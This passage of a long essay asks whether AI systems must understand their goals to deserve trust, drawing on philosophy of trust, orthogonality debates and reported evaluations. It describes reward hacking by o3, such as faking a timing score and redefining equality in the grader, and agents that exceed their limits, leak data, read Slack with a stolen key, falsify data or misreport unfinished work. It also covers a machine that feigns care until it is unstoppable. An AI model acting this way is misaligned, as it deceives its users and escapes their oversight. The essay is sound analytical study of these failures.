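The first premise is also doubtful. Buechner's model of trust, devised with Herman Tavani, requires the trusted party to be responsible for the task, and Buechner adds that it must know that it is responsible. But a nurse who forgets to read the rota is responsible for her shift without knowing it. A later version of the model requires self-trust, and Buechner concludes from it that trusting a machine is never rational. As he states the new conditions, however, they apply to the trusting agent, not the trusted one. A person with self-trust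 could meet them while trusting a machine that has none.

### Trusting the people behind the machine

On the original model, Buechner accepts that people can trust some machines as stand-ins for human beings. Passengers who trust an airline's ticket machine are really trusting the staff who run the airline, and can do so as long as the machine works properly. This is close to Sutrop's view. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, likewise requires the technology to be reliable and the people around it to be trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if every person in it has goodwill and every machine is reliable.

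If we are really trusting the people rather than the machine, then the people have to understand the goal and act on it competently. The staff at Taum Sauk understood the goal but did not act on it competently.

### What each account costs

We can compare the accounts by asking which of the four abilities a machine would need, under each account, to deserve trust. None of their authors discusses the abilities in these terms, so the answers are inferences from the conditions they set for trust.

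| Account | Recognise success | Predict what would help | Say why it is wanted | Notice a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill (Baier) | Yes | To some extent | Not always | Not always |
| Shared interests (Hardin) | Yes | Yes | At least roughly | Often |
| Commitment (Hawley) | Yes | Yes, before committing | No | No |
| Function (Simion and Kelp) | If its function requires it | If its function requires it | If its function requires it | If its function requires it |
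| Proven reliability | No | No | No | No |
| Reported reliability (Dorsch and Deroy) | No | Only its own errors | No | No |

Whether a machine must understand its goal to deserve trust therefore depends on which account of trust one accepts. Those who think trust requires goodwill or shared interests can say that it must, and can explain why betrayal is worse than a breakdown. But they have to say that people who claim to trust their own car and distrust a neighbour's rusty one are mistaken or speaking loosely. Kelp and Simion also worry that some systems diagnose certain cancers better than doctors do, but patients will refuse their help if they believe the systems can't be trusted. This risk may be smaller than it looks, since people take tablets every day without expecting goodwill from them.

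On the function account, a machine needs understanding only if its function requires it, but this implies that a machine can be trustworthy even when its function is harmful. Reliability accounts are the easiest to apply, because people can test a machine without settling what it understands. However, they offer little guidance when a machine is new or its circumstances have changed, and they do not account for betrayal.

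If trusting a machine means trusting the people behind it, that trust can still be betrayed, and the machine doesn't need to understand anything. However, as Durán and Pozzi point out, systems that learn can behave in ways their designers did not foresee, and then it may be unclear whether anyone has betrayed the user. On this view, a hospital could trust a robot that understood nothing about patients, but someone on its staff would have to notice when the distant ward stopped getting its antibiotics.

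## Whether understanding a goal leads a system to pursue it

The hospital could try to relieve its staff of this job by giving the robot more instructions, such as never to decline a request for an antibiotic and never to leave medicines at an empty desk. But nobody can anticipate everything, which is one reason to think a machine must understand its goal before people can trust it. Some people also believe the converse, that a machine will pursue its goal properly once it understands it. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe a related, usually unspoken assumption that more intelligent machines will be safer.

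### Cases that nobody foresaw

Marcus and Davis (2019), in *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, gave a version of the first argument for AI. Programs of the time could pick out the baseball player Derek Jeter in a photograph. But they did not know that there is only one Derek Jeter, so they could not tell that a photograph showing two of him must be a fake. Marcus and Davis thought that a machine needed a grasp of time, space and causality before anyone could trust it as a housekeeper. One can set out the reasoning like this:

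1. No specification gives the right instruction for every situation that a machine will meet in an open-ended world.
2. In the situations it leaves out, a machine that does not grasp its goal will fail.
3. Nobody may rightly trust a machine in situations where it will fail.
4. So nobody may rightly trust a machine that does not grasp its goal in the situations its specification leaves out.

Marcus and Davis write about understanding the world rather than understanding a goal, but without some idea of cause and effect, a robot could hardly understand why it matters that an antibiotic is late.

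Premise 1 seems right for hospitals and homes, though not for a game of Go. *Rebooting AI*, by Marcus and Davis, makes the same exception for closed systems with fixed rules. Outside such systems, even a general safeguard can have gaps. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its owner specifies. The owner wants to get their mother out of a burning building. As a precaution, the device also makes it extremely unlikely that the owner will ever press a "regret" button. When things go badly, the owner reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls on them before they can press it.

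Premise 2 is more doubtful, because broad competence may substitute for understanding. A delivery robot that steers around anything solid can get past a dropped tray or a film crew, even if nobody foresaw either and it doesn't understand why wards need medicines. Its designers could also make it stop and call a porter whenever its sensors detect something unfamiliar. This fails when a situation looks ordinary, as the readings at Taum Sauk did. The premise is therefore most plausible when a system can recognize a problem only by understanding the purpose of its work.

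Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, defends something close to premise 2. He saw no hope of robust intelligence without "deep understanding", partly because systems that learned from data did badly when a new situation differed from their training. Their failures exposed a weakness but didn't show that only understanding could fix it. Some of the evidence is also out of date. In 2019 Marcus and Davis asked Google whether George Washington owned a computer, and none of the first ten results gave the right answer. Language models now answer such questions easily. They may have acquired some understanding, as a defender of premise 2 can argue, but if every success in a new situation counts as proof of understanding, no result could show the premise to be wrong, and it can't help a buyer decide which machine to trust.

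Premise 3 is hard to deny, but it supports only a rather modest conclusion. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 deliveries a year, of which 20 involve something nobody foresaw, and it fails in all 20. A porter who understands the goal handles those 20 but mislays one medicine in every 200, or 50 a year. The hospital might reasonably prefer the robot, unless the 20 failures happen during floods and fires, when a late medicine does far more harm. It could also keep the robot to routine deliveries. Marcus and Davis themselves accept that people can keep machines that lack understanding if they greatly restrict what those machines may do.

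### Clever enough to know better

Marcus and Davis also suggest that understanding would remove a worry raised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a powerful machine that is told to make paper clips and turns the whole world into them. They say a machine that understood the world well enough could be given a general instruction not to harm people. But someone would still have to give it that instruction and make it obey.

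Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, makes a bolder claim. The nanny of the title is a machine that its makers have told to make people happy, and that plans to put everybody on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in pleasure. Loosemore finds it incoherent to suppose that a machine could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and still think that benevolence required this. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's example of a machine, trained to recognise smiles, that fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. A simple version of their argument runs:

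1. A machine that could overpower humanity would have to be extremely intelligent.
2. A machine that intelligent would understand what its makers meant by their instructions.
3. A machine that understood what its makers meant would do it.
4. So a machine that could overpower humanity would do what its makers meant.

Bostrom denies premise 3. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he considers a programmer who tries to write down a goal that captures human happiness. An article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies goes through some of his examples. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom accepts that the machine may know that nobody meant this. But its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, is what the programmers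 wrote, not what they meant. He adds that it might still try to find out what they meant, so that it could pretend to care until they could no longer stop it. In that case, a better understanding of people would make the machine more dangerous.

Rob Bensinger makes the same distinction with a genie that knows what its master wants and does not care. He also explains why programmers cannot simply tell the machine to do what they mean. They would have to give that instruction to an early version that is too simple to understand it, so they must supply a rough criterion instead. The machine may later fully understand what they wanted, but it will use the rough criterion to decide how to change itself.

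Language models weaken this point about timing. They learn a great deal about what people mean from text before developers train them to follow instructions, so developers can try to direct a model's behaviour towards something it already understands. Bensinger's distinction still holds, because this training might fail. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that the training doesn't have to succeed perfectly. A machine that pursues a long-term goal as hard as it can may do terrible damage if the goal is slightly wrong, but to follow instructions safely, a machine mainly needs motives that lead it to reject dangerous options.

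### Loosemore's argument from fallibility

Loosemore expects his opponents to say that the nanny would hear its makers' protests and reply "I don't care." He has an argument against this, which amounts to a defence of premise 3:

1. An intelligent machine would know that its reasoning could go wrong, for example because its concepts were vague or it had to cut a search short.
2. If its makers protested that a plan was not what they meant, this would be evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong.
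3. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible.
4. No coherent machine could know that it was fallible and also treat its conclusions as infallible.
5. So an intelligent machine would not carry on regardless.

Loosemore attacks an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He predicts that a machine built on it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to consider more of the context.

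An online reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, agrees that the doctrine is crazy but denies that Yudkowsky relies on it. This amounts to rejecting premise 3 of the argument from fallibility. The nanny can accept the protests as excellent evidence about what people want, revise its beliefs and start the drip anyway, because its goal is to produce happiness, not to do what people want. Loosemore answered that Steve Omohundro, another researcher who had warned about such machines, readily agreed in conversation that the doctrine was implicit in the designs under discussion. Even if Omohundro was right about those designs, this does not show that a machine must think itself infallible to ignore a protest, since a burglar can ignore a householder's protests without thinking himself infallible.

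The argument does work for a machine whose goal is already to do what its makers meant. Such a machine would have to treat their protests as evidence that it had made a mistake by its own standard. But Loosemore was trying to show that intelligence would produce such a machine, so he cannot assume that the machine already has this goal.

Loosemore also proposes a safeguard, "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called the general idea extremely good, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why the machine would do that before consulting them if it had been told to consult them first. In a longer version of the essay, also published by IEET, he adds that designers need not rank efficiency above everything else, so they could give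 the check priority.

This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's example, and it may be good engineering. But the safety then comes from the machine's design rather than its understanding, since a machine with the same understanding and no checking code could still go ahead. The check also has to work in practice. A delivery robot that must ask the pharmacist before dropping a ward from its round would not be much safer if it asked at three in the morning and treated no reply as approval.

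### Two notions of intelligence

Bostrom's position rests on what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that people who combine it with predictions of superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. They state the argument they are criticising as follows:

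1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, meaning that it might lead to human extinction.

One can reconstruct their objection in four premises:

1. The prediction of an uncontrollable AI concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to reflect on goals.
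2. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.
3. If the two claims use different senses of "intelligence", the argument is invalid.
4. If they use the same sense, at least one of them is false or lacks support.
5. So the argument does not establish its conclusion.

The fourth premise needs the most defence. If both claims are about general intelligence, it is unclear why the machine could not reflect on a bad goal and revise it, as people sometimes do. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear how the machine becomes a danger. A program that excels at Go has no information about anything outside the game. To threaten anyone, it would need thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of that thought would never reach "Some things are more important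 than me winning at Go". Allowing the first thought but ruling out the second seems arbitrary to them.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that all intelligence is instrumental. He therefore denies premise 1 of the objection, at least as far as it treats reflection on goals as something beyond instrumental intelligence. Suppose the paper-clip machine considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only criterion for comparing the two goals is the number of paper clips, and keeping its present goal will nearly always lead to more of them. Häggström allows for odd exceptions. The machine would change its goal if, for example, a stronger machine captured it and promised it 10¹⁷ paper clips in return.

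Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from concluding that it is true. A Go-playing machine could consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility". But if that phrase means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false when killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, and a more intelligent machine would be less likely to believe it. Häggström argues that the machine could also learn, for instance, that killing people increases the world's suffering, and still have no reason to care. This is his reply to the objection that the machine would know people don't mean "bad for winning at Go" when they call something bad.

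Häggström concedes that he might be wrong if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and that would motivate any agent who discovered them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He admits that, if it holds, his assumption that a machine can have a stable goal of making paper clips begs the question. He is sceptical of the Tall Order but does not rule it out.

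The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards moral realism and 41 per cent towards moral internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements carry some motivation with them. Even if both views are true, a superintelligence would not necessarily act morally. A strict internalist can accept that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics and feel no inclination to behave well, but would deny that the professor sincerely makes the moral judgements in those papers. Likewise, if a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, the internalist would conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung notes is not comforting.

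Dung disagrees with Müller and Cannon about part of premise 4, denying that a machine able to reflect on a goal is therefore likely to correct it. A machine might be the best in the world at working out what it ought to do and still have no motive to do it. Müller and Cannon had considered this as a way to repair the risk argument, but thought the claim that moral insight can exist without moral motivation needed its own defence. Dung offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, where programs have collected rewards in video games by moving in circles instead of playing as intended. Developers can train a program to be skilful at earning almost any reward, so in these systems the skill does not determine the goal. Dung leaves open whether the much wider abilities of a superintelligence could also come from training on almost any reward.

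Dung's distinction refutes the claim that understanding guarantees good conduct, since one possible machine that understands and does not care is a counterexample. It does not show that such machines are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people move from the claim that such machines are possible to the claim that they are likely, and so overstate the chance of hostile AI. Experiments can partly answer how often understanding and good conduct go together in practice.

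### When understanding changes the goal

Häggström, Dung and Bostrom all assume that a machine will normally keep the final goal it starts with. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls the usual reason for this "the finality argument":

1. A rational agent has a well-defined final goal and judges every action by it.
2. Changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it.
3. So a rational agent will not change its final goal.

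Totschnig attacks premise 1, because it treats the goal as separate from what the agent believes about the world. His own argument has roughly these steps:

1. A machine with general intelligence would keep developing its understanding of the world, including itself.
2. What it took its goal to mean would depend on that understanding.
3. It would also know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, and which values it recognised would depend on that understanding too.
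4. So as its understanding developed, it might reinterpret its goal or give it up.

Totschnig illustrates reinterpretation with a question from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks whether something still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. A machine that decided it did not would have a reason to stop before it used up the world. Programmers could try to avoid the question by specifying an alloy and a shape in exact units, but units also depend on theories. A metre, for example, is the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. If physicists found that their ideas of light or time were badly confused, the machine would be like someone today whose instructions mentioned phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

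Reinterpretation may matter less than Totschnig expects, even though no definition is perfectly fixed. Scientists adopted the present definition of the metre in 1983, and everyday measurements were not noticeably affected. Vaguer goals leave more room for reinterpretation to change what a system does. If a hospital told its robot to serve the patients' interests, a new theory of what is good for people could change almost everything the robot did.

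Totschnig considers the point about authority decisive, but Häggström and Dung could accept that the machine would know that people expect goals to rest on values, and still deny that this knowledge would make it drop a goal that rested on none. Häggström also says that if a machine gave up paper clips for something worthier, making paper clips was never its final goal. This protects the finality argument, but if nobody can tell what a machine's final goal is until it has finished learning, the assurance that it will never change that goal is of little use to its owner.

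Totschnig concludes that people can stop fearing the paper-clip machine, but must also stop hoping for a superintelligent servant that stays loyal for ever. The first conclusion does not follow, because if nobody can predict which values a machine will come to recognise, nobody can rule out values as bad for people as the goal of making paper clips. The second is more convincing, and it gives people a reason, as a machine's understanding grows, to have less trust that it will keep the goal they gave it. The nurses might be glad if the robot gave up its target for delivery times after learning what antibiotics do, but less glad if it did so after deciding that hospitals have no authority to set its goals.

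## What experiments with language models show

Bostrom's paper-clip machine pursues exactly the goal its programmers wrote, but programs that learn from rewards can also go wrong by learning a goal that nobody wrote. Researchers first studied this in small game worlds, using programs that could not answer questions about what they were supposed to do. In later experiments, researchers could put these questions to language models, which often answered correctly even when they behaved wrongly.

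### Competent at the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) studies programs that keep their skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes one of its experiments, in which a program earned rewards for opening boxes and each box took one key. The program was trained with more boxes than keys, then tested with more keys than boxes. In the test, it kept collecting keys competently, although most of them were no longer useful.

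If there are 10 boxes and 3 keys in training, a program whose goal is to open boxes will collect all 3 keys. So will a program whose goal is to collect keys, and as long as it also opens boxes along the way, the two will earn the same reward. The training rewards therefore don't favour either program. With 3 boxes and 10 keys, the first program needs only 3 keys, but the second will go after all 10.

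*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) describes this more generally. A program's behaviour can appear to serve a goal other than the intended one if training was not varied enough, or if something that accompanied the intended goal in training no longer does so later. Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the program must have been able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. By this definition, a delivery robot that cannot get through a locked door has not misgeneralised its goal, but one that could reach the ward and goes to the charging point instead may have.

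Shah and colleagues also found the fault in Gopher, an early language model from DeepMind. They gave the model worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of unknown letters before doing a sum. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a needless question.

The key collector could predict which moves would get it a key, so it had something like the second of the four abilities that might make up understanding a goal. The experiment shows that skill can carry over to new conditions without the intended goal. But the program's only information about what its designers wanted was the rewards, which fitted both goals, so the experiment can't show how a program would behave if it knew what they wanted.

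More knowledge of the world may not help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers a program that plans with two internal models, one of how the world changes and one of what earns rewards. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model makes the program better at reaching the wrong goal, as when a program that wrongly values keys uses a better map to find more of them.

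### Knowing what the user wanted

Language models learn from human writing and can usually say what the person setting a task wants. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, has studied "reward hacking", which means getting a high score by exploiting a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the task. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concentrates on OpenAI's o3, though METR saw similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

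In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already calculated the correct answer, so o3 wrote code that found and returned that answer. The code also disabled a step needed to measure the running time, which made the program look almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 changed the meaning of "equals" in the scoring software so any answer it gave would match.

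METR then asked o3 10 times whether its plan for the graphics task followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its cheating did follow the user's intention, so it was not just answering "no" to every suspicious-sounding question. At least on the graphics task, o3 could recognize that the stated goal did not capture what the user wanted. METR adds that models like this can explain which behaviour is undesirable and why.

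METR also tried telling o3 in advance what was wanted, by adding different instructions to another task. METR ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Instructions to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 runs out of 20.

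o3's behavior on the graphics task is a fairly direct counterexample to the claim that understanding a goal is enough for pursuing it. Loosemore expected an intelligent machine to treat its makers' protests as evidence that it had made a mistake. The model produced its plan even though it could state the objection its makers would raise.

METR asked its question after o3 had produced the plan, so o3 could have recognised the cheat when prompted without having been aware that it was wrong while planning it. With OpenAI's help, METR checked samples of o3's private reasoning and found the same shortcuts described there as in its visible output. This makes it hard to call the shortcuts accidents, but it does not show that o3 thought of them as unwanted at the time. METR also suggests that o3 might have seen the tasks as games that allowed unconventional solutions, and accepts that even the version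 about scientists was somewhat contrived.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, but in every run of one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. The rate may have been higher in RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program. People who did METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in the same way. However, people also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

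METR attributes the cheating to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high reward, as cheating often does. The habit can persist even when cheating can't work. In one group of programming tasks, the agent often assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them, although there were none. A model could therefore learn from people's writing what they want, but its rewards could still train it to do something else.

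### Whether newer models still do it

Some newer models cheat much less. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested models in 25 scenarios that gave them a chance to reward hack. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports much higher rates for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%).

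Differences in understanding probably don't explain a range from 0.8% to 62.8%. Gray Swan did not measure what the models understood, but it would be surprising if Gemini 3.8 Flash usually couldn't tell that a user who asked for working software wanted working software. Training seems a likelier explanation, and Gray Swan says that models often learn to cheat during training. Even the lowest rate is not negligible, since an agent that had 50 such chances a day would cheat about twice in a working week.

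OpenAI tested whether an earlier pair of models would respect limits that nobody had stated. It gave them extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier way to get an answer in a nearby system outside the exercise. The GPT-6 Astra system card, published with the model in September 2026, reports that the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on that system 55.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, and solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately. OpenAI had not trained Astra on this kind of trap but had penalised cheating on other tasks, so Astra's good conduct seems to have carried over to a new situation.

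The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the same model with less reassuring results. Its tests took place in a simulated world that included internet sites. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code into other people's software. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, Astra's reasoning addressed the limits of the task every time, but Astra often overstepped them anyway. It frequently asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases its reasoning identified them as automated.

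When the institute explicitly wrote that the internet was out of bounds, the attacks fell from 12% of runs to 0.4%, or 2 in 500. Such an instruction had almost no effect on o3. Someone who links good conduct to understanding could say that Astra had been unsure what the user wanted, and behaved well once it knew. This explains the drop, but not the runs in which Astra asked for permission and then went ahead without it.

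The institute is also unsure how much its result shows, because Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated and was sometimes right about the evidence. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the risk to real companies is lower. But in earlier incidents, models called parts of a real environment simulated and then overstepped their limits.

### Acting properly and reporting properly

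Hacking exercises are a strange place to look for ordinary good conduct, so OpenAI also put models to work in simulated offices, with email, web browsers and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a written policy telling the model when it had to stop and get the user's approval. The percentages are the share of runs with each kind of bad outcome:

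| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths without any further training. Following it takes some understanding, since a model has to recognise when it is about to make a purchase, but the model doesn't have to understand why the user would mind. This counts against the claim that a model must understand a goal to behave well, at least where somebody has foreseen the problem. The policy did nothing to stop Astra leaking data.

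Some failures come from misunderstanding. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. If it had understood why the user wanted fewer messages, it might have left the alerts on.

Others are harder to classify. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had each model continue them while another model simulated the software's responses. A monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user had asked Astra to find out why some notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Astra presumably understood that the user wanted an explanation of the duplicates. OpenAI attributes failures like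 this to a mixture of overeagerness and reading instructions too permissively, as if anything not clearly prohibited were allowed. Overeagerness is a fault of motive and permissive reading is a fault of interpretation, but either can lead to the same action.

OpenAI dropped plans to release the next version of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model fell short on staying within its authority and on communicating what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model was less "lazy" about difficult tasks, but the persistence that helps a model finish such tasks can also lead it to exceed its limits.

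In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the system card's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents at work. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

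The models had come across these obstacles, which the summary calls "known obstacles". A model that leaves one out has the information to recognise that it didn't finish the job, but the user doesn't. The tests cannot show whether the model was hiding the obstacle or had judged it unimportant, but this makes little difference to the user. A delivery robot that obeyed every rule about lifts and wards but didn't report a missing antibiotic would be more dangerous in one way than a clumsier robot that reported it, because nobody would know to send a replacement.

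The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn’t do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 coding agents to review collections of files, then compared each final report with a record of what the agent had opened. In two-thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those runs, or more than half of all runs, it did not tell the user. In many of the reports, the agent claimed to have read everything. Agents that overclaimed missed planted defects almost twice as often as those that had gone through every file.

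In all these tests, a model may behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. OpenAI found that models which reasoned a lot about how they would be graded respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests, although people usually assume that models behave better when tested. This may be because a model that thinks its environment is artificial has less reason to be careful. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests are probably more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often each one respects warnings.

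### Asking models about their own aims

If users could find out a model's aims by asking it, they could decide whether to trust it before it did any harm. The difference between what it understands and what it pursues would then matter less.

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues tested whether language models can describe their own learned behaviour. They gave models further training on examples of a behaviour, such as always choosing a gamble over a safer option, without describing the behaviour in words or training the models to describe it. When asked about themselves, models trained on gambles said they were inclined to take risks, and models trained to write insecure code said that their code was insecure.

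A sceptic could say that such a model is only summarising its training examples, as an outsider could. *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua, Korbak and colleagues (2024), tests this objection. The researchers trained one model to predict features of its own answers to imagined questions, such as whether it would favour a short-term or long-term option. They trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. If the record were all that mattered, the second model should have predicted the first model's answers just as well, but the first predicted them better. When further training changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

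These results concern fairly simple behaviour, and this kind of self-description may not need a complex mechanism. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small adjustment to a model was enough to produce it, and that it did not extend from one kind of task to another. A model that accurately describes its taste for gambles may therefore describe its other habits inaccurately.

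The agents' behaviour during tasks gives more reason for doubt. METR found that models said their developers had trained them to be safe, so they would never do anything like reward hacking, and then did it. In a simulated research project set by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, GPT-6 Astra occasionally falsified data. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

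The two groups of results are compatible. Betley and colleagues trained a model to behave in a certain way without training how it described itself, whereas developers train their products to describe themselves as honest and helpful, and separately reward them for finishing tasks. The developers' training could easily teach a model to describe itself favourably whether or not the description is true. So a model's report of an unflattering aim is probably stronger evidence than its report of a good one.

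A model can also describe its behaviour accurately without understanding its goal. A model that reports preferring gambles has recognised a pattern in its behaviour, but it may not understand why it was trained that way. Such a report could still be useful. A hospital would want its robot to report that it always put speed first, even if the robot did not understand what antibiotics were for.

### Rules and reasons

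In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document that describes how they should behave and that the company uses to train them. The previous version was a list of separate principles. The new one explains the reasons behind them because, Anthropic wrote when announcing the change, models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways". The company expects a model that knows the reasons to apply them in situations that no rule covers. It also grants that specific rules have advantages, such as making a model more predictable.

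In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic aims for more than the ability to recite reasons. It wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct any rule the company might come up with, and to find the best action where such rules would fail. A delivery robot with this kind of understanding could say why its goal is wanted and notice when the goal as stated doesn't serve that purpose.

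Developers could test whether teaching a model the reason for a rule helps it handle cases that the rule's wording does not cover. They would teach two copies of one model the rule "Never leave medicines at an empty desk", and tell only one of them the reason, which is that medicines should reach somebody who can take charge of them. Then they would send both copies to a desk where the only person is a visitor's small child. The copy with only the rule might leave the medicines there because the desk is not empty, but the copy that was told the reason should not. A fair test would also include cases where the reason misleads. For example, the second copy might leave a vaccine in a locked office because nobody could take it, if no one had mentioned that the vaccine had to stay cold.

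In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with a single broad principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalised from it well enough to stop expressing a desire for power, even though the principle did not mention power. More detailed principles gave better control over particular harms. A broad principle is not quite the same as a reason for a rule, but the result suggests that developers would lose something by relying on only broad or only detailed principles.

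Apollo's research project on the welfare of AI models provides more direct evidence of how reasons affect a model's behavior, though the reasons were in the instructions rather than the training. GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. At the earlier rate, it would have falsified labels in about 34 of these runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

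It is less clear that the reason itself produced this effect. Explaining the harm also tells a model that accuracy matters, and a bare order not to falsify labels might have worked as well. Apollo did not regard the low rates it found as strong evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. METR had also given o3 a similar reason, that scientists were depending on its work, but o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. A reason seems to help a model that is already disposed to act on it.

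Comparing the scores of finished models can't settle the question. In Gray Swan's scenarios, Anthropic's best models reward hacked more often than OpenAI's and far less often than Google's, but the companies' training differs in too many ways to attribute these differences to Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic also does not rely on understanding alone. In the constitution, it asks for "genuine care and ethical motivation" as well as practical wisdom, and it would have little reason to ask for both if a model that knew the reasons could be counted on to act on them.

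## What verification can establish

Tests like these cover only the situations somebody tried, so even 20,000 runs without a falsified label don't guarantee that the next run won't have one. A mathematical proof can cover every run of a program, so it might let people trust a machine without finding out what it understands.

### Proving a short program correct

This program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

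```
read n
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n do
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
write s
```

If n is 4, it writes 10. That test covers one value of n, and a proof has to cover them all. It uses three statements:

- The precondition must be true before the program starts: n is a whole number and n ≥ 0.
- The postcondition should be true when it finishes: s = 1 + 2 + … + n.
- The loop invariant must be true every time the program reaches the test "i < n": s is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to i, and i ≤ n.

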